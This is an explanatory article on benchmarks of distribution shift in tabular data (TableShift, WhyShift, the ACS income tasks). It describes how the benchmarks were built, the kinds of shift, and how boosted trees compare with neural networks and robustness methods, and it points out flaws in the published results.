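# Benchmarks of distribution shift in tabular data: states, hospitals and years

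## Predicting from tables when the population changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model was trained on and the data it is later used on. It is common with tabular data. For example, a bank fits a credit model to last year's applicants and applies it to this year's, or a hospital buys a risk score that a vendor developed on patients elsewhere. Models often lose accuracy under such shifts. Since the early 2020s, researchers have built public benchmarks, which are fixed collections of datasets with scoring rules, to measure this loss and test whether any training method prevents it. Much of the evidence comes from two of these benchmarks, TableShift and WhyShift, both from 2023.

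### Rows, columns and an outcome

In a tabular prediction task, each row of a table describes one case (a person, a loan, a hospital stay) and each column records one fact about it. The model uses a new row's columns to predict another fact, the outcome, which nobody knows yet or which would be expensive to find out. Most outcomes in this literature are yes or no. The model gives the probability of a yes, and anything above one half usually counts as a yes. Accuracy is the share of rows the model gets right.

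The American Community Survey (ACS), which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year, is the standard census example. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) turned its public records into several prediction tasks, one of which asks whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year. The national table for 2018 has 1,664,500 rows and ten columns, including age, race and sex. Guessing the more common answer every time gives 63.1% accuracy, logistic regression gives 77.1%, and gradient-boosted trees, the method described below, give 79.7%. Even with more than a million rows to learn from, the trees get about one person in five wrong, presumably in part because ten columns are not enough to determine what somebody earns. The data cover all fifty states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018, so a researcher can train a model on one place or year and test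 it on another.

One hospital task is to predict whether a diabetic patient will be readmitted within 30 days of going home. The records come from *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates* (Strack, DeShazo and colleagues, 2014), which selected almost 70,000 inpatient stays from a large clinical database. The stays span 1999 to 2008 and 130 US facilities. Each row has more than 50 columns, including the patient's age, the days spent in hospital, the number of laboratory tests and medications, and the visits in the previous year.

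### How gradient-boosted trees work

A decision tree passes a row through a series of tests on single columns (is the patient over 60? did the stay exceed five days?) until the row reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, so the prediction for a row x is f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x). Training starts from a constant guess and builds the trees one at a time. At each step, it computes the current sum's error on every training row, grows a small tree that groups rows with similar errors, and adds that tree to the sum.

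*XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), the paper behind the best-known version of boosted trees, gives the rule for the number in each leaf. For squared error, it is the sum of the remaining errors in the leaf divided by n + λ, where n is the number of rows in the leaf and λ is a penalty set by the user. With λ = 1, a leaf of three rows that are each 1 too low adds 0.75, while a leaf of 99 such rows adds 0.99, so the penalty shrinks the values of small leaves more. XGBoost then scales down every new tree by a constant factor, which leaves room for later trees to improve the model. When a split uses a value that is missing, the row follows a default branch chosen during training. This is convenient for survey and hospital records, which have many missing values.

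Gradient-boosted trees became the default method for tabular data because they were fast and won many competitions. Of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published in 2015, 17 used the boosted-tree library XGBoost and 11 used deep neural networks, by Chen and Guestrin's count. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets, with training sets of up to 10,000 rows for the main comparison. Trees did better however long the search for good settings went on. Part of the reason seems to be that outcomes in tables change abruptly as the inputs vary. When the researchers smoothed the outcomes in the training data, trees lost a good deal of accuracy and neural networks hardly any, which suggests that the networks had already been missing the abrupt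 changes. Useless columns, which are common in tables, also hurt the networks more than the trees.

That lead has since narrowed. On the 51 small and medium-sized tables of *TabArena* (2025), newer neural networks and tabular foundation models match or beat boosted trees. Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many tables, which predict for a new table from labelled rows given as context, without retraining. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets and finds that the foundation models match or beat the others on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned trees and conventional networks still do better on larger tables and on what the paper calls grouped data, where the test rows come from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital or country. Grouped data is the case closest to distribution shift. Several of the paper's authors develop tabular foundation models,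 so the advantage it reports for trees and conventional networks runs against their own interest.

### Domains and the shift gap

A domain is a group of records that share an origin or an attribute, such as a state, a hospital, a year or a type of insurance. Researchers train a model on one or more source domains, then test it on a target domain. Whoever designs the test chooses the domains. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) split the patients in the readmission records by the route through which they came to hospital, with the emergency room as the target and the other 20 routes as the source.

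The usual way to test a model is to set aside some rows at random, train on the rest and score the model on the rows set aside. This measures source accuracy, which is enough for some purposes. *Beyond IID* describes two people with the same table of card payments. One wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up. A random split suits her because the payments she cares about come from the same historical pool as her training data. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens. He has to test on payments later than any in his training data, because a random split would make his model look better than it will be in use.

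Source accuracy and target accuracy, then, are accuracy on unseen records from the source and from the target. (Many papers say in-distribution and out-of-distribution, or ID and OOD.) The shift gap is the second minus the first, for one fixed model:

shift gap = target accuracy − source accuracy

A negative gap means that accuracy is lower on the target population. Gardner and colleagues report a gap of −5.94 percentage points for a tuned boosted-tree model on the readmission task, and −1.25 on a version of the income task with New England as the target. A gap can also be positive. When Ding and colleagues trained on one state and tested on another, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and they called the results unpredictable. The whole gap should not be attributed to the model, because the target may be harder to predict even for a model trained there.

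### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the recorded columns of a row and y for its outcome. The joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of the two, splits into a product:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), is how common each kind of row is, and the second, p(y|x), is the probability of the outcome for people with that row. A change in p(x) is called covariate shift, or X-shift. For example, the target state may have more retired people or fewer graduates. A change in p(y|x) is called conditional shift, or Y|X-shift, and many papers call it concept shift. It means that people whose recorded columns are identical have different chances of the outcome in the two places. A 40-year-old nurse with the same degree and hours might usually earn over $50,000 in one state and usually less in another.

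X-shift and Y|X-shift call for different remedies. Under pure X-shift, the right prediction for each row is the same everywhere, so a single good model could in principle serve both domains. It may still be less accurate in the target, either because many rows there are of a kind that was rare in the source and that the model learned badly, or because the target has more people whose outcomes are hard to predict anywhere. Under Y|X-shift, the right prediction itself changes. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced WhyShift, points out that a model may then have to do worse in one domain to do well in another.

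Label shift is a change in p(y), the overall frequency of the outcome. Strictly, it also requires that p(x|y), the distribution of columns within each outcome, stays fixed. For example, an illness might become rarer but produce the same test results in those who have it. Strict label shift nearly always causes Y|X-shift too. Suppose half the source patients have the illness, and a certain set of results is four times as common among the ill as among the healthy. Then a source patient with those results is ill with probability 0.8. If only a fifth of target patients have the illness, a target patient with the same results is ill with probability 0.5.

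A change in how common the outcome is does not establish label shift, because X-shift alone can cause it. An older population has more illness even if the risk at each age is the same everywhere. The change is hard to interpret, although it is easy to observe given some labelled target records. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" more loosely, for any shift in which p(y) changes, whether or not anything else does, and they expect almost every real shift to be an unknown mixture of all three kinds.

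One reason these shifts mix is that a single cause can change several distributions at once. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when the distribution of an unrecorded variable changes. If the variable affects the outcome only through the columns, the result is pure X-shift. If it affects the outcome, which in turn affects the columns (as a disease affects symptoms), the result is strict label shift. But if it directly affects both, p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all change together.

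### What a row leaves out

People usually label a photograph "dog" by looking at it, so the evidence for the label is in the pixels and remains there when the camera or the country changes. A person's recorded income, by contrast, isn't worked out from their census row. It depends on the local economy, employers, family and luck, and the row contains a few traces of these at best.

Liu and colleagues give this argument, as a conjecture, for expecting Y|X-shift in tables more than in images, with an exception for images with very noisy labels. Their example is disease, which depends on diet, exercise and smoking, though a medical table may record none of these. Sometimes the missing cause belongs to the place rather than the person. Each US state has its own rules on who can get food stamps, as Reddy and colleagues note, so two households with identical rows can have different outcomes because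 they live in different states. In a later paper by an overlapping team, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) add that most research on shift has dealt with X-shift because it dominates in vision and language.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Fix one row, say a 70-year-old diabetic with a particular set of test results, and let the outcome be a return to hospital within 30 days. For patients with this row the probability is 0.8 if they have nobody at home to help with their medication, and 0.3 if they have somebody. The table has no column for this. In the source, 80% of the patients with this row have no help; in the target, 20%. The same row then means:

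- in the source, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70
- in the target, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

Help at home has the same effect in both places and differs only in how common it is. Because the columns don't record it, the disease itself appears to behave differently. A model that has learned the source perfectly will predict a return for every such patient. The table below shows how its accuracy on this row changes.

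| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a return, given the row | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of predicting a return for everyone | 70% | 40% |
| Accuracy of the best single prediction for the row | 70% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the source's best rule if the table recorded help at home | 78% | 72% |

Accuracy falls by 30 points. No model using these columns could avoid ten of those points, because the best prediction in the target (no return) is right only 60% of the time. The model loses the other 20 by still making the prediction that was best in the source. Another million rows from the source would not help, since they would only make the estimate of 0.70 more precise.

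If the table also recorded whether patients had help at home, the model could predict a return for those without help and no return for the rest, and the gap on this row would shrink from −30 points to −6. The remaining gap would count as X-shift, because help at home would now be a recorded column and only its frequency would differ. Whether a shift is X-shift or Y|X-shift therefore depends on what the table records as well as on what happened in the world.

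### Methods meant to help

Ordinary training pools the source rows and minimises the average error over them. "Robustness method" is the umbrella term here for any training method meant to keep accuracy under shift, and there are several families:

- Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains for the worst case over a set of distributions close to the training data.
- Domain generalization trains on several labelled domains and looks for patterns that hold in all of them, so that the model works on an unseen one.
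- Label-shift methods try to keep accuracy steady when the outcome becomes more or less common.
- Reweighting counts some source rows more heavily than others, to make the source resemble the target or to stop large groups from swamping small ones.
- Domain adaptation uses records from the target, often without their outcomes, to fit the model to the place where it will work.

Each family of methods assumes a particular kind of change. Reweighting and much of domain adaptation match the source's mix of rows to the target's. This is a sensible answer to X-shift, but it would not help the patient in the example, whose row is the same in both places. Liu and colleagues list DRO and methods that look for stable causal relationships as the usual answers to Y|X-shift, but these methods learn only from the source, and in the example nothing in the source data points to 0.40.

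We therefore need evidence on which methods stay accurate when the state, hospital or year changes. When accuracy falls, we also need to know whether the cause is a different mix of people or different outcomes for people with the same recorded characteristics.

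## How TableShift and WhyShift were built

TableShift and WhyShift both use prediction tasks that Ding and colleagues published in 2021 to replace Adult, an older census dataset. More than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used Adult, which had become the field's standard test case.

### From Adult to the ACS tasks

Adult has 48,842 rows, each with 14 facts about one person, and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The documentation gives the source only as a "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several Census Bureau data products. Ding and colleagues identified the source by searching the 400 or more variables in the 1994 Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, for ones whose values matched Adult's. They found exact matches for 13 of Adult's 15 variables (the 14 facts and the income outcome).

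Adult records only whether a person's income was above $50,000. The rebuilt dataset has actual incomes, so the researchers could test how much that threshold mattered. In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be right about most Black people and most women by predicting that almost none of them earned more than $50,000. Logistic regression is 85% accurate on Adult overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women, even though models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. When the researchers moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, both the model's accuracy and its measured unfairness changed a great deal, so findings from Adult depend partly on the choice of threshold.

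Adult also can't be used to study shift between states or years, because it covers a single year and has no column for the state where a person lives.

The American Community Survey solves this problem because the Census Bureau asks the same questions in every state, every year. Participation is mandatory, which keeps response rates high. Ding and colleagues made five tasks from the survey data. The table below gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, and of boosted trees, on the 2018 national data.

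| Task | People included | Outcome | Constant guess | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Over 16, in work, income of at least $100 | Earns more than $50,000 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public coverage | Under 65, income below $30,000 | Has public health insurance | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Mobility | Aged 18 to 35 | Lived at the same address a year ago | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Employment | Aged 16 to 90 | Has a job | 56.7% | 78.5% |
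| Travel time | Over 16, employed | Commutes for more than 20 minutes | 56.3% | 65.0% |

The age limits on the mobility task make it harder. Over 90% of the general population stay at the same address from one year to the next, so without the limits, always guessing that a person stayed would be very accurate. Even among young adults, boosted trees beat that constant guess by only two points. A mobility model's accuracy in a new state will therefore depend heavily on the share of people there who have moved.

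With 51 places and five years of data, each task comes in 255 versions, all with the same columns. Within one year, there are 51 × 50 = 2,550 pairs of different source and target places. A free Python package, folktables, downloads the records and builds the tables. Four of TableShift's 15 tasks and three of WhyShift's original five datasets come from the same survey.

### TableShift's fifteen tasks

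Gardner and colleagues wanted a varied collection that other researchers could use without much preparation. Each dataset had to be public and documented, with real rather than simulated records. It needed at least 1,000 rows, a yes-or-no outcome, and at least three columns, not all of the same type. Well-tuned standard models also had to show a statistically significant shift gap on it.

Much of the work was assembling the tables. The sepsis task combines more than 40,000 files, and the childhood lead task combines nearly 100. TableShift's software builds each table from the original files and prepares the columns in a standard way, so different teams can test their models on the same data.

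The table below lists the tasks by the size of the gap. Each gap is for the tuned boosted-tree model (XGBoost or LightGBM) that was more accurate on validation records from the source. The last column shows whether the source contains several labelled domains.

| Task and outcome | Splitting variable | Target | Shift gap (points) | Several source domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments: pupil's next answer is correct | School | 10 schools | −34.49 | Yes |
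| HELOC: repayment of a home-equity credit line | Outside estimate of credit risk | Estimate of 63 or lower | −22.58 | No |
| Public health insurance: low-income person under 65 has it | Disability | People with a disability | −14.46 | No |
| College Scorecard: college has a low completion rate | Type of institution | Eight types, including seminaries and art schools | −11.16 | Yes |
| ICU mortality: patient dies in hospital | Insurance | Medicare and Medicaid | −6.30 | Yes |
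| Sepsis: begins within six hours | Time in intensive care | More than 47 hours | −6.05 | No |
| Readmission: diabetic patient returns within 30 days | Route of admission | Emergency room | −5.94 | Yes |
| Childhood lead: blood level above the reference value | Poverty | Poorer households | −5.12 | No |
| Diabetes: person has a diagnosis | Race and ethnicity | Everyone except white non-Hispanic people | −4.48 | Yes |
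| Hypertension: person over 50 has a diagnosis | Body mass index | Overweight and obese people | −4.36 | No |
| ICU stay: lasts more than three days | Insurance | Medicare | −3.39 | Yes |
| Voting: person votes for president | Region | The South | −2.58 | Yes |
| Food stamps: household with a child receives them | Region | East South Central states | −2.39 | Yes |
| Unemployment: adult is out of work | Education | No high-school qualification | −1.28 | Yes |
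| Income: above $56,000 | Region | New England | −1.25 | Yes |

Voting seems not to meet the suite's own rule. Its gap, which has a standard error of 1.6 points, is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, below the usual significance threshold of about two. The other 14 gaps exceed that threshold, most of them by a wide margin.

The last column matters because domain generalization methods need at least two labelled source domains to compare. Ten tasks meet this requirement, including the readmission task, with 20 source domains, and ASSISTments, which comes from an online tutoring platform and has about 700 schools. The other five tasks divide people into two groups, such as those with and without a disability, and use one group as the target, which leaves only one source domain.

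Two tasks don't seem to fit neatly into these two sets. The diabetes task is one of the ten, although its split is described as having only white non-Hispanic people in the source. The hypertension task has both underweight and normal-weight people in its source but is counted as having one domain. Checking how the code defines the groups would help anyone comparing domain generalization methods on the suite.

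### Two splits that follow the outcome

The credit and public insurance tasks have two of the three largest gaps, in large part because of how Gardner and colleagues split the data.

HELOC stands for home equity line of credit, a loan that a homeowner can draw on with the house as security. The records come from a machine-learning competition run by FICO, a credit-scoring company. The outcome is whether a borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months of opening the account. One column is an outside service's estimate of the applicant's credit risk, where a higher number means a safer borrower. Applicants with an estimate above 63 form the source, and the rest form the target. Gardner and colleagues took this cut-off from the model that won the competition.

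The splitting variable strongly predicts the outcome, because the estimate is designed to predict credit trouble. The winning entrant had presumably chosen 63 because it helped separate good borrowers from bad ones. Splitting there puts mostly reliable borrowers in the source and many more unreliable ones in the target. Gardner and colleagues justify the split by the "credit gap" in the United States, where Black and Hispanic applicants tend to have lower scores. A lender that had dealt only with high-scoring customers and then began accepting everyone else would face a similar shift, but few lenders would do this without changing their model.

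For the insurance task, the source contains people without disabilities and the target contains people with disabilities. All are under 65 and have incomes below $30,000. The stated reason for this split is realistic, since surveys often miss disabled people and a model might have to serve a group that its training data excluded. But a disability can itself qualify an American under 65 for Medicaid or Medicare, the two main public insurance programmes, so the splitting variable again helps to determine the outcome, and public coverage is bound to be more common in the target.

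These two tasks, along with ASSISTments and College Scorecard, are the four where the frequency of the outcome changes most between source and target, and the only four with gaps of more than ten points. A change in frequency can lower accuracy even when a model has learned nothing that could fail to transfer. Suppose 20% of source cases and 50% of target cases are a yes, and the model always answers "no". Its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, a gap of −30 points. A real model uses the columns and will usually do better, but a change in the outcome's frequency can still change its accuracy a lot.

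The three tasks split by region have much smaller gaps, between −1.25 and −2.58 points. They are the closest in the suite to the ordinary case of a model trained in one part of the country and used in another.

### WhyShift's sources and targets

Liu and colleagues designed WhyShift to show the type of shift behind each loss of accuracy. Earlier tabular tests often used one demographic group, such as white men, for training and another for testing. The researchers found that a model trained on the larger group performed nearly as well on the smaller group as a model trained for that group, so they studied shifts between places and years instead. They also point out that organisations often have plenty of data from one city or state and little from the next one they enter.

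Three of the five datasets are the income, mobility and public coverage tasks from the ACS. The other two concern traffic. The task in US Accident is to use 47 columns on weather and road conditions to predict whether an accident causes a long delay. The task in Taxi is to use seven columns on place and time to predict whether a ride in New York City, Bogotá, Quito or Mexico City takes more than 30 minutes.

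WhyShift has 22 "settings", each made up of one source and all its targets. In 18 of them, the source and targets are different places. In two, they are different years within either New York or California, with 2010 as the source and 2014, 2017 and 2021 as the targets. The last two are artificial. The researchers found that nearly all the losses between places came mainly from Y|X-shift, so they created X-shift deliberately by resampling Californians by age. In one of these settings, 80% of the source comes from the younger group (under 25) and 80% of the target from the older group. In the other, both figures are 90%.

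The main comparison uses one target from each of seven settings. The table below shows how much accuracy the best XGBoost model loses for each pair and which type of shift accounts for most of the loss.

| Dataset | Source → target | Loss (points) | Main type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | Y\|X-shift |
| Public coverage | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | Y\|X-shift |
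| Taxi | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | Y\|X-shift |
| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | X-shift |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | Y\|X-shift |
| Mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | Y\|X-shift |
| Public coverage | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | X-shift |

California to Puerto Rico is the best-known of these pairs, and it is extreme. In the records, 41% of workers in California earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% in Puerto Rico. A model trained on California is about 72% accurate in Puerto Rico, while predicting that no one there earns more than $50,000 would be 89% accurate. The California model's accuracy falls by more than five percentage points on only 14 of the 50 possible targets.

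WhyShift's most quoted number is 169, the count of source-target pairs in the seven settings, not including the artificial setting. The three ACS tasks have 50 targets each, which makes 150 pairs. US Accident adds 13, Taxi three and the later years three. Each of the three ACS tasks uses a single source state: California for income, Mississippi for mobility and Nebraska for public coverage. Their 150 pairs are therefore far from independent evidence, because an oddity in the Nebraska data would affect 50 of them.

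In the main text, Liu and colleagues say that all 169 pairs lost more than eight points of accuracy, but this can't be right. Their appendix gives 169 as the number of all pairs in these settings, whatever the loss, and separately counts the pairs that lost more than five points. That count is 92 for the five settings other than US Accident. For US Accident it is given as 31, which must be a misprint because the setting has only 13 targets. Even if all 13 are counted, at most 105 of the 169 pairs lost more than five points, and fewer still can have lost more than eight. The percentages given for types of shift therefore describe a smaller set of pairs than the main text suggests.

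In August 2025, Liu and colleagues revised the paper under a new title, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. The revision covers 8 datasets (up from 5), 172 source-target pairs (up from 169), 45 methods (up from 22) and 90,000 model configurations (up from 86,000). Since there are only three more pairs, moves between US states presumably still make up most of the evidence. As of October 2025, the public software package, *WhyShift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), still listed only the original five datasets, and its code had last changed in November 2023.

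### What the selection hides

TableShift includes only tasks with a significant gap in accuracy between the original and shifted data, so researchers can't use it to estimate how often models lose accuracy when the distribution shifts. Tasks where accuracy rose significantly were also eligible, but accuracy fell in all 15 tasks. In Ding and colleagues' tests between states, accuracy sometimes rose.

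For two tasks, the results also influenced the choice of split. Gardner and colleagues tried several admission routes as the target for the readmission task before settling on the emergency room. For sepsis, they first split the records by hospital, found no gap, and used length of stay instead. This is a reasonable way to build a hard test, but it means that the suite's median gap of −5.12 points is no guide to what a hospital or a bank should expect.

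The selection is less of a problem for comparing methods. If anything, it puts boosted trees at a disadvantage, because the gap rule would have excluded any task on which the tuned trees kept their accuracy while other methods lost theirs. The bigger problem is that 15 hand-picked tasks are a small and mixed sample, so an average over them can depend on two or three tasks. ASSISTments has the largest gap, which is based on ten schools.

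WhyShift has a different selection effect. Liu and colleagues picked its seven featured targets so that the share of the loss due to Y|X-shift ranges from almost none to nearly all. They did this to test whether the ranking of methods changes with the type of shift. The seven losses range from 6.4 to 21.6 points and are no more typical than TableShift's.

The appendix is more useful on this point because it covers every target for each source. The 12 state-to-state settings built on the ACS contain 600 pairs, and models lost more than five points in 283 of them (47%). The share varies widely with the source and the task. Training in South Dakota to predict income led to a loss that large on 9 of 50 targets, and training in Nebraska to predict public coverage did so on 39 of 50. The 47% is a better indication of how common large losses are than the featured pairs, although the researchers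 also chose the sources, and it is unusual to train a model in one state and use it unchanged in another.

The later paper *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, avoids this choice by using all 2,550 state pairs for each of the three ACS tasks. The full set is still not a sample of real deployments, since it gives a move from Wyoming to Vermont the same weight as one from Texas to California.

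The two suites also differ in their training data, which can matter more than the choice of target. Both have an income task from the ACS with boosted trees as the standard model. TableShift trains on nine of the ten census regions, including Puerto Rico, and tests on New England, where the gap is −1.25 points. WhyShift's featured gap is −10.3 points, from training on California alone and testing on Puerto Rico. The income thresholds also differ slightly. A company with customers across the country is closer to TableShift's case, while one expanding from its home state is closer to WhyShift's.

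All 15 TableShift tasks use US records, and the original WhyShift data are also from the US, except for taxi rides in three Latin American cities. Several outcomes, such as food stamps and public insurance, depend on rules specific to the United States. TableShift includes medical and credit data, which are absent from WhyShift's original five datasets.

Every outcome is binary, and many were made by splitting a quantity at a threshold, such as income, the length of a taxi ride or the level of lead in a child's blood. The threshold affects how hard the task is and how much the frequency of the outcome changes between domains. About half of Californian workers earn more than $50,000, but only about one in nine Puerto Rican workers do. A lower threshold would give a different shift gap for the same people and columns, just as a different threshold changed the results on Adult.

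## Comparisons of trees, neural networks and robustness methods

Researchers have run three large comparisons of prediction methods on tabular data under distribution shift, one published in 2022 and two in 2023. In all three, gradient-boosted trees were among the most accurate methods on the target data, and no robustness method reliably beat them. Tabular foundation models have since caught up with trees on many ordinary benchmarks, but there is much less evidence about their performance under shift.

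A method can do well in these comparisons through high target accuracy or a small shift gap, and the two measures often favour different methods. On TableShift's food stamps task, Gardner and colleagues report that CatBoost, a version of boosted trees, is 84.9% accurate in the source states and 82.5% accurate in the target states, a gap of −2.4 points. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), a domain generalization method, goes from 81.2% to 79.5%, a gap of −1.7 points. Despite its smaller gap, IRM misclassifies three more households in every hundred than CatBoost does in the target states.

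An agency choosing a model for the target states should therefore prefer CatBoost. The gap is useful instead for judging how far accuracy measured in one place will hold in another. A small gap alone does not make a model good, because a model that predicts "no" for everyone has no gap if the outcome is equally common in both places.

### Accuracy within subgroups

The earliest of the three comparisons covered groups within a single population. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, which ranged from 1,000 credit applicants to 499,350 people in the ACS income data. They tried more than 340,000 configurations (choices of settings such as tree depth or learning rate), or about 2,500 for each kind of model on each dataset.

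Each model learned from everyone in the training data. The researchers then measured its accuracy separately in four groups, defined by two yes-or-no attributes that were usually race and sex. They looked at accuracy in the worst-off group and at the difference between groups. The 17 kinds of model were:

- four tree methods, including random forests, which average many trees grown separately
- logistic regression, a support vector machine and a plain neural network
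- seven robustness methods, most of them versions of DRO
- three methods from research on algorithmic fairness, which try to equalise some measure across groups

CVaR-DRO, one version of DRO, minimises the average loss on the worst-predicted fraction of the training rows, for example the worst tenth. Another version, Group DRO, concentrates on whichever labelled group currently has the highest loss. Both are designed to directly reduce the kind of failure the study measured, while the trees only minimised average loss.

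The trees still matched or beat the robustness and fairness methods on all eight datasets. On three of the four largest, XGBoost was significantly more accurate than the DRO methods, both overall and in the worst-off group. Another method had the highest worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant. Trees also took less computation to train and were less sensitive to their settings, which matters because few organisations will try thousands of configurations.

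This is good evidence that boosted trees perform about as well as the alternatives for minorities within a population. It is weaker evidence about moving a model to a new population, since every group was already in the training data. Liu and colleagues found that models carried over well between demographic groups on five of these eight datasets, which left robustness methods little room to improve the results.

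### TableShift's 19 methods

TableShift tests models on groups that are missing from the training data. Gardner and colleagues gave each of 19 methods 100 tuning trials per task and kept the configuration with the best accuracy on validation rows from the training groups. They used no rows from the missing groups for training or selection, just as someone with no data from a new population would have to do.

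Three of the methods are boosted trees and six are neural networks, of which one is a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP) and five are designed for tabular data. DRO and Group DRO aim to improve worst-case performance, and two others address label shift. The remaining six are domain generalization methods. CORAL, MMD and DANN train the network to represent rows from different source domains in the same way. IRM and VREx penalise predictors that suit some source domains better than others, and MixUp trains on blends of existing rows.

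The researchers divided each method's target accuracy on a task by the best target accuracy any method reached on it, then averaged these ratios over tasks. CatBoost scored 99.4%. FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, was second with 96.8%, followed by XGBoost, LightGBM and the network SAINT with 96.4% each. Group DRO scored 96.2%, the plain network 96.1% and VREx, in last place, 87.6%. The researchers concluded that no method consistently beat the three versions of boosted trees.

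CatBoost was the only tree model ahead in that ranking, as XGBoost and LightGBM were about level with a plain neural network. CatBoost had the highest target accuracy outright on six of the 15 tasks. LightGBM led on hypertension by 3.5 points, the neural network NODE led on hospital readmission by 0.6, and a label-shift method led on income by 0.5.

The averages below are percentages, and the gaps are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures. The published source and target averages cover the ten tasks with several labelled source domains, but some methods could not run on all ten, so the averages do not all cover the same tasks. The last two columns use the published accuracies for each task to compare 17 of the methods on the nine tasks that all 17 completed.

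| Method | Type | Tasks in published average | Source | Target | Target, nine shared tasks | Gap, nine shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 10 | 86.2 | 79.4 | 81.8 | −3.5 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 10 | 85.7 | 78.3 | 80.5 | −4.5 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 10 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 80.3 | −4.4 |
| NODE | Neural network | 10 | 85.3 | 78.1 | 80.3 | −4.0 |
| Plain network (MLP) | Neural network | 10 | 84.5 | 77.4 | 79.5 | −4.0 |
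| ResNet | Neural network | 10 | 84.4 | 77.3 | 79.4 | −4.0 |
| TabTransformer | Neural network | 10 | 83.5 | 75.9 | 78.2 | −4.3 |
| FT-Transformer | Neural network | 8 | 86.6 | 79.4 | – | – |
| SAINT | Neural network | 8 | 86.8 | 78.7 | – | – |
| DRO | Worst case | 10 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 79.4 | −3.9 |
| Group DRO | Worst case | 9 | 83.2 | 79.1 | 79.1 | −4.1 |
| Adversarial label DRO | Label shift | 9 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 79.2 | −4.2 |
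| Label group DRO | Label shift | 10 | 82.9 | 75.9 | 78.0 | −3.8 |
| CORAL | Domain generalization | 9 | 82.4 | 77.7 | 77.7 | −4.7 |
| MMD | Domain generalization | 9 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | −5.1 |
| DANN | Domain generalization | 9 | 81.6 | 77.0 | 77.0 | −4.6 |
| MixUp | Domain generalization | 9 | 80.7 | 75.2 | 75.2 | −5.6 |
| IRM | Domain generalization | 9 | 80.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 | −5.1 |
| VREx | Domain generalization | 9 | 78.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | −6.6 |

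One of the paper's main findings is that robustness methods can narrow the gap, but only by lowering source accuracy. The published averages seem to show this, with a gap of −4.1 points for Group DRO, compared with −6.8 for CatBoost and −7.1 for the plain network.

But Group DRO's average leaves out ASSISTments, the tutoring task with about 700 schools, where training by school was impractical. Every method that ran on ASSISTments lost between 34 and 38 points there, which widened that method's average gap by about three points. On the nine shared tasks, the plain network's average gap is −4.0 and CatBoost's is −3.5, the smallest. The six domain generalization methods have wider gaps than any of the trees or networks. DRO and label group DRO, which ran on ASSISTments, have average gaps of −7.0 across all ten tasks, almost the same as the plain network's.

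So most of the apparent narrowing comes from the missing task. The finding that most of the robustness methods are less accurate in the source than the plain network does hold up, but their gaps are not clearly smaller. Differences of a few tenths of a point in the table are weak evidence either way, because some of the source test sets are small (the one for the voting task has only 520 people).

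### When a constant answer does as well

Many of TableShift's published accuracies match, to three decimal places, the accuracy of a model that gives the same answer for every row. In the childhood lead task, 2.9% of children in the source and 8.0% in the target have a blood lead level above the reference value. Answering "no" for every child is therefore 97.1% accurate in the source and 92.0% in the target. All 12 methods that ran on the task have exactly these accuracies. The gap of −5.1 points is the difference in how common high lead levels are, so the task can't be used to tell which methods are better.

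The results on the sepsis task are nearly the same. Eleven of the 12 methods match the 92.5% target accuracy of always predicting the same class, and LightGBM reaches 92.8%. On the HELOC credit task, eight of the 12, including XGBoost, match the accuracy of always predicting one class, which is right for 74.5% of source borrowers and 43.1% of target borrowers. CatBoost is much better in the target, at 58.2%, but always predicting the other class would have scored 56.9% there.

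Matching accuracies don't prove that a model gave a constant answer, but so many exact matches would be hard to explain otherwise. The matches also affect how to read the low scores of the domain generalization methods. DANN has the same accuracy as a constant answer on five of the nine tasks it ran on, and VREx does on four. These methods apparently often failed to learn anything useful from the source, which better tuning might have fixed. That is a different failure from learning a pattern that doesn't carry over to the target.

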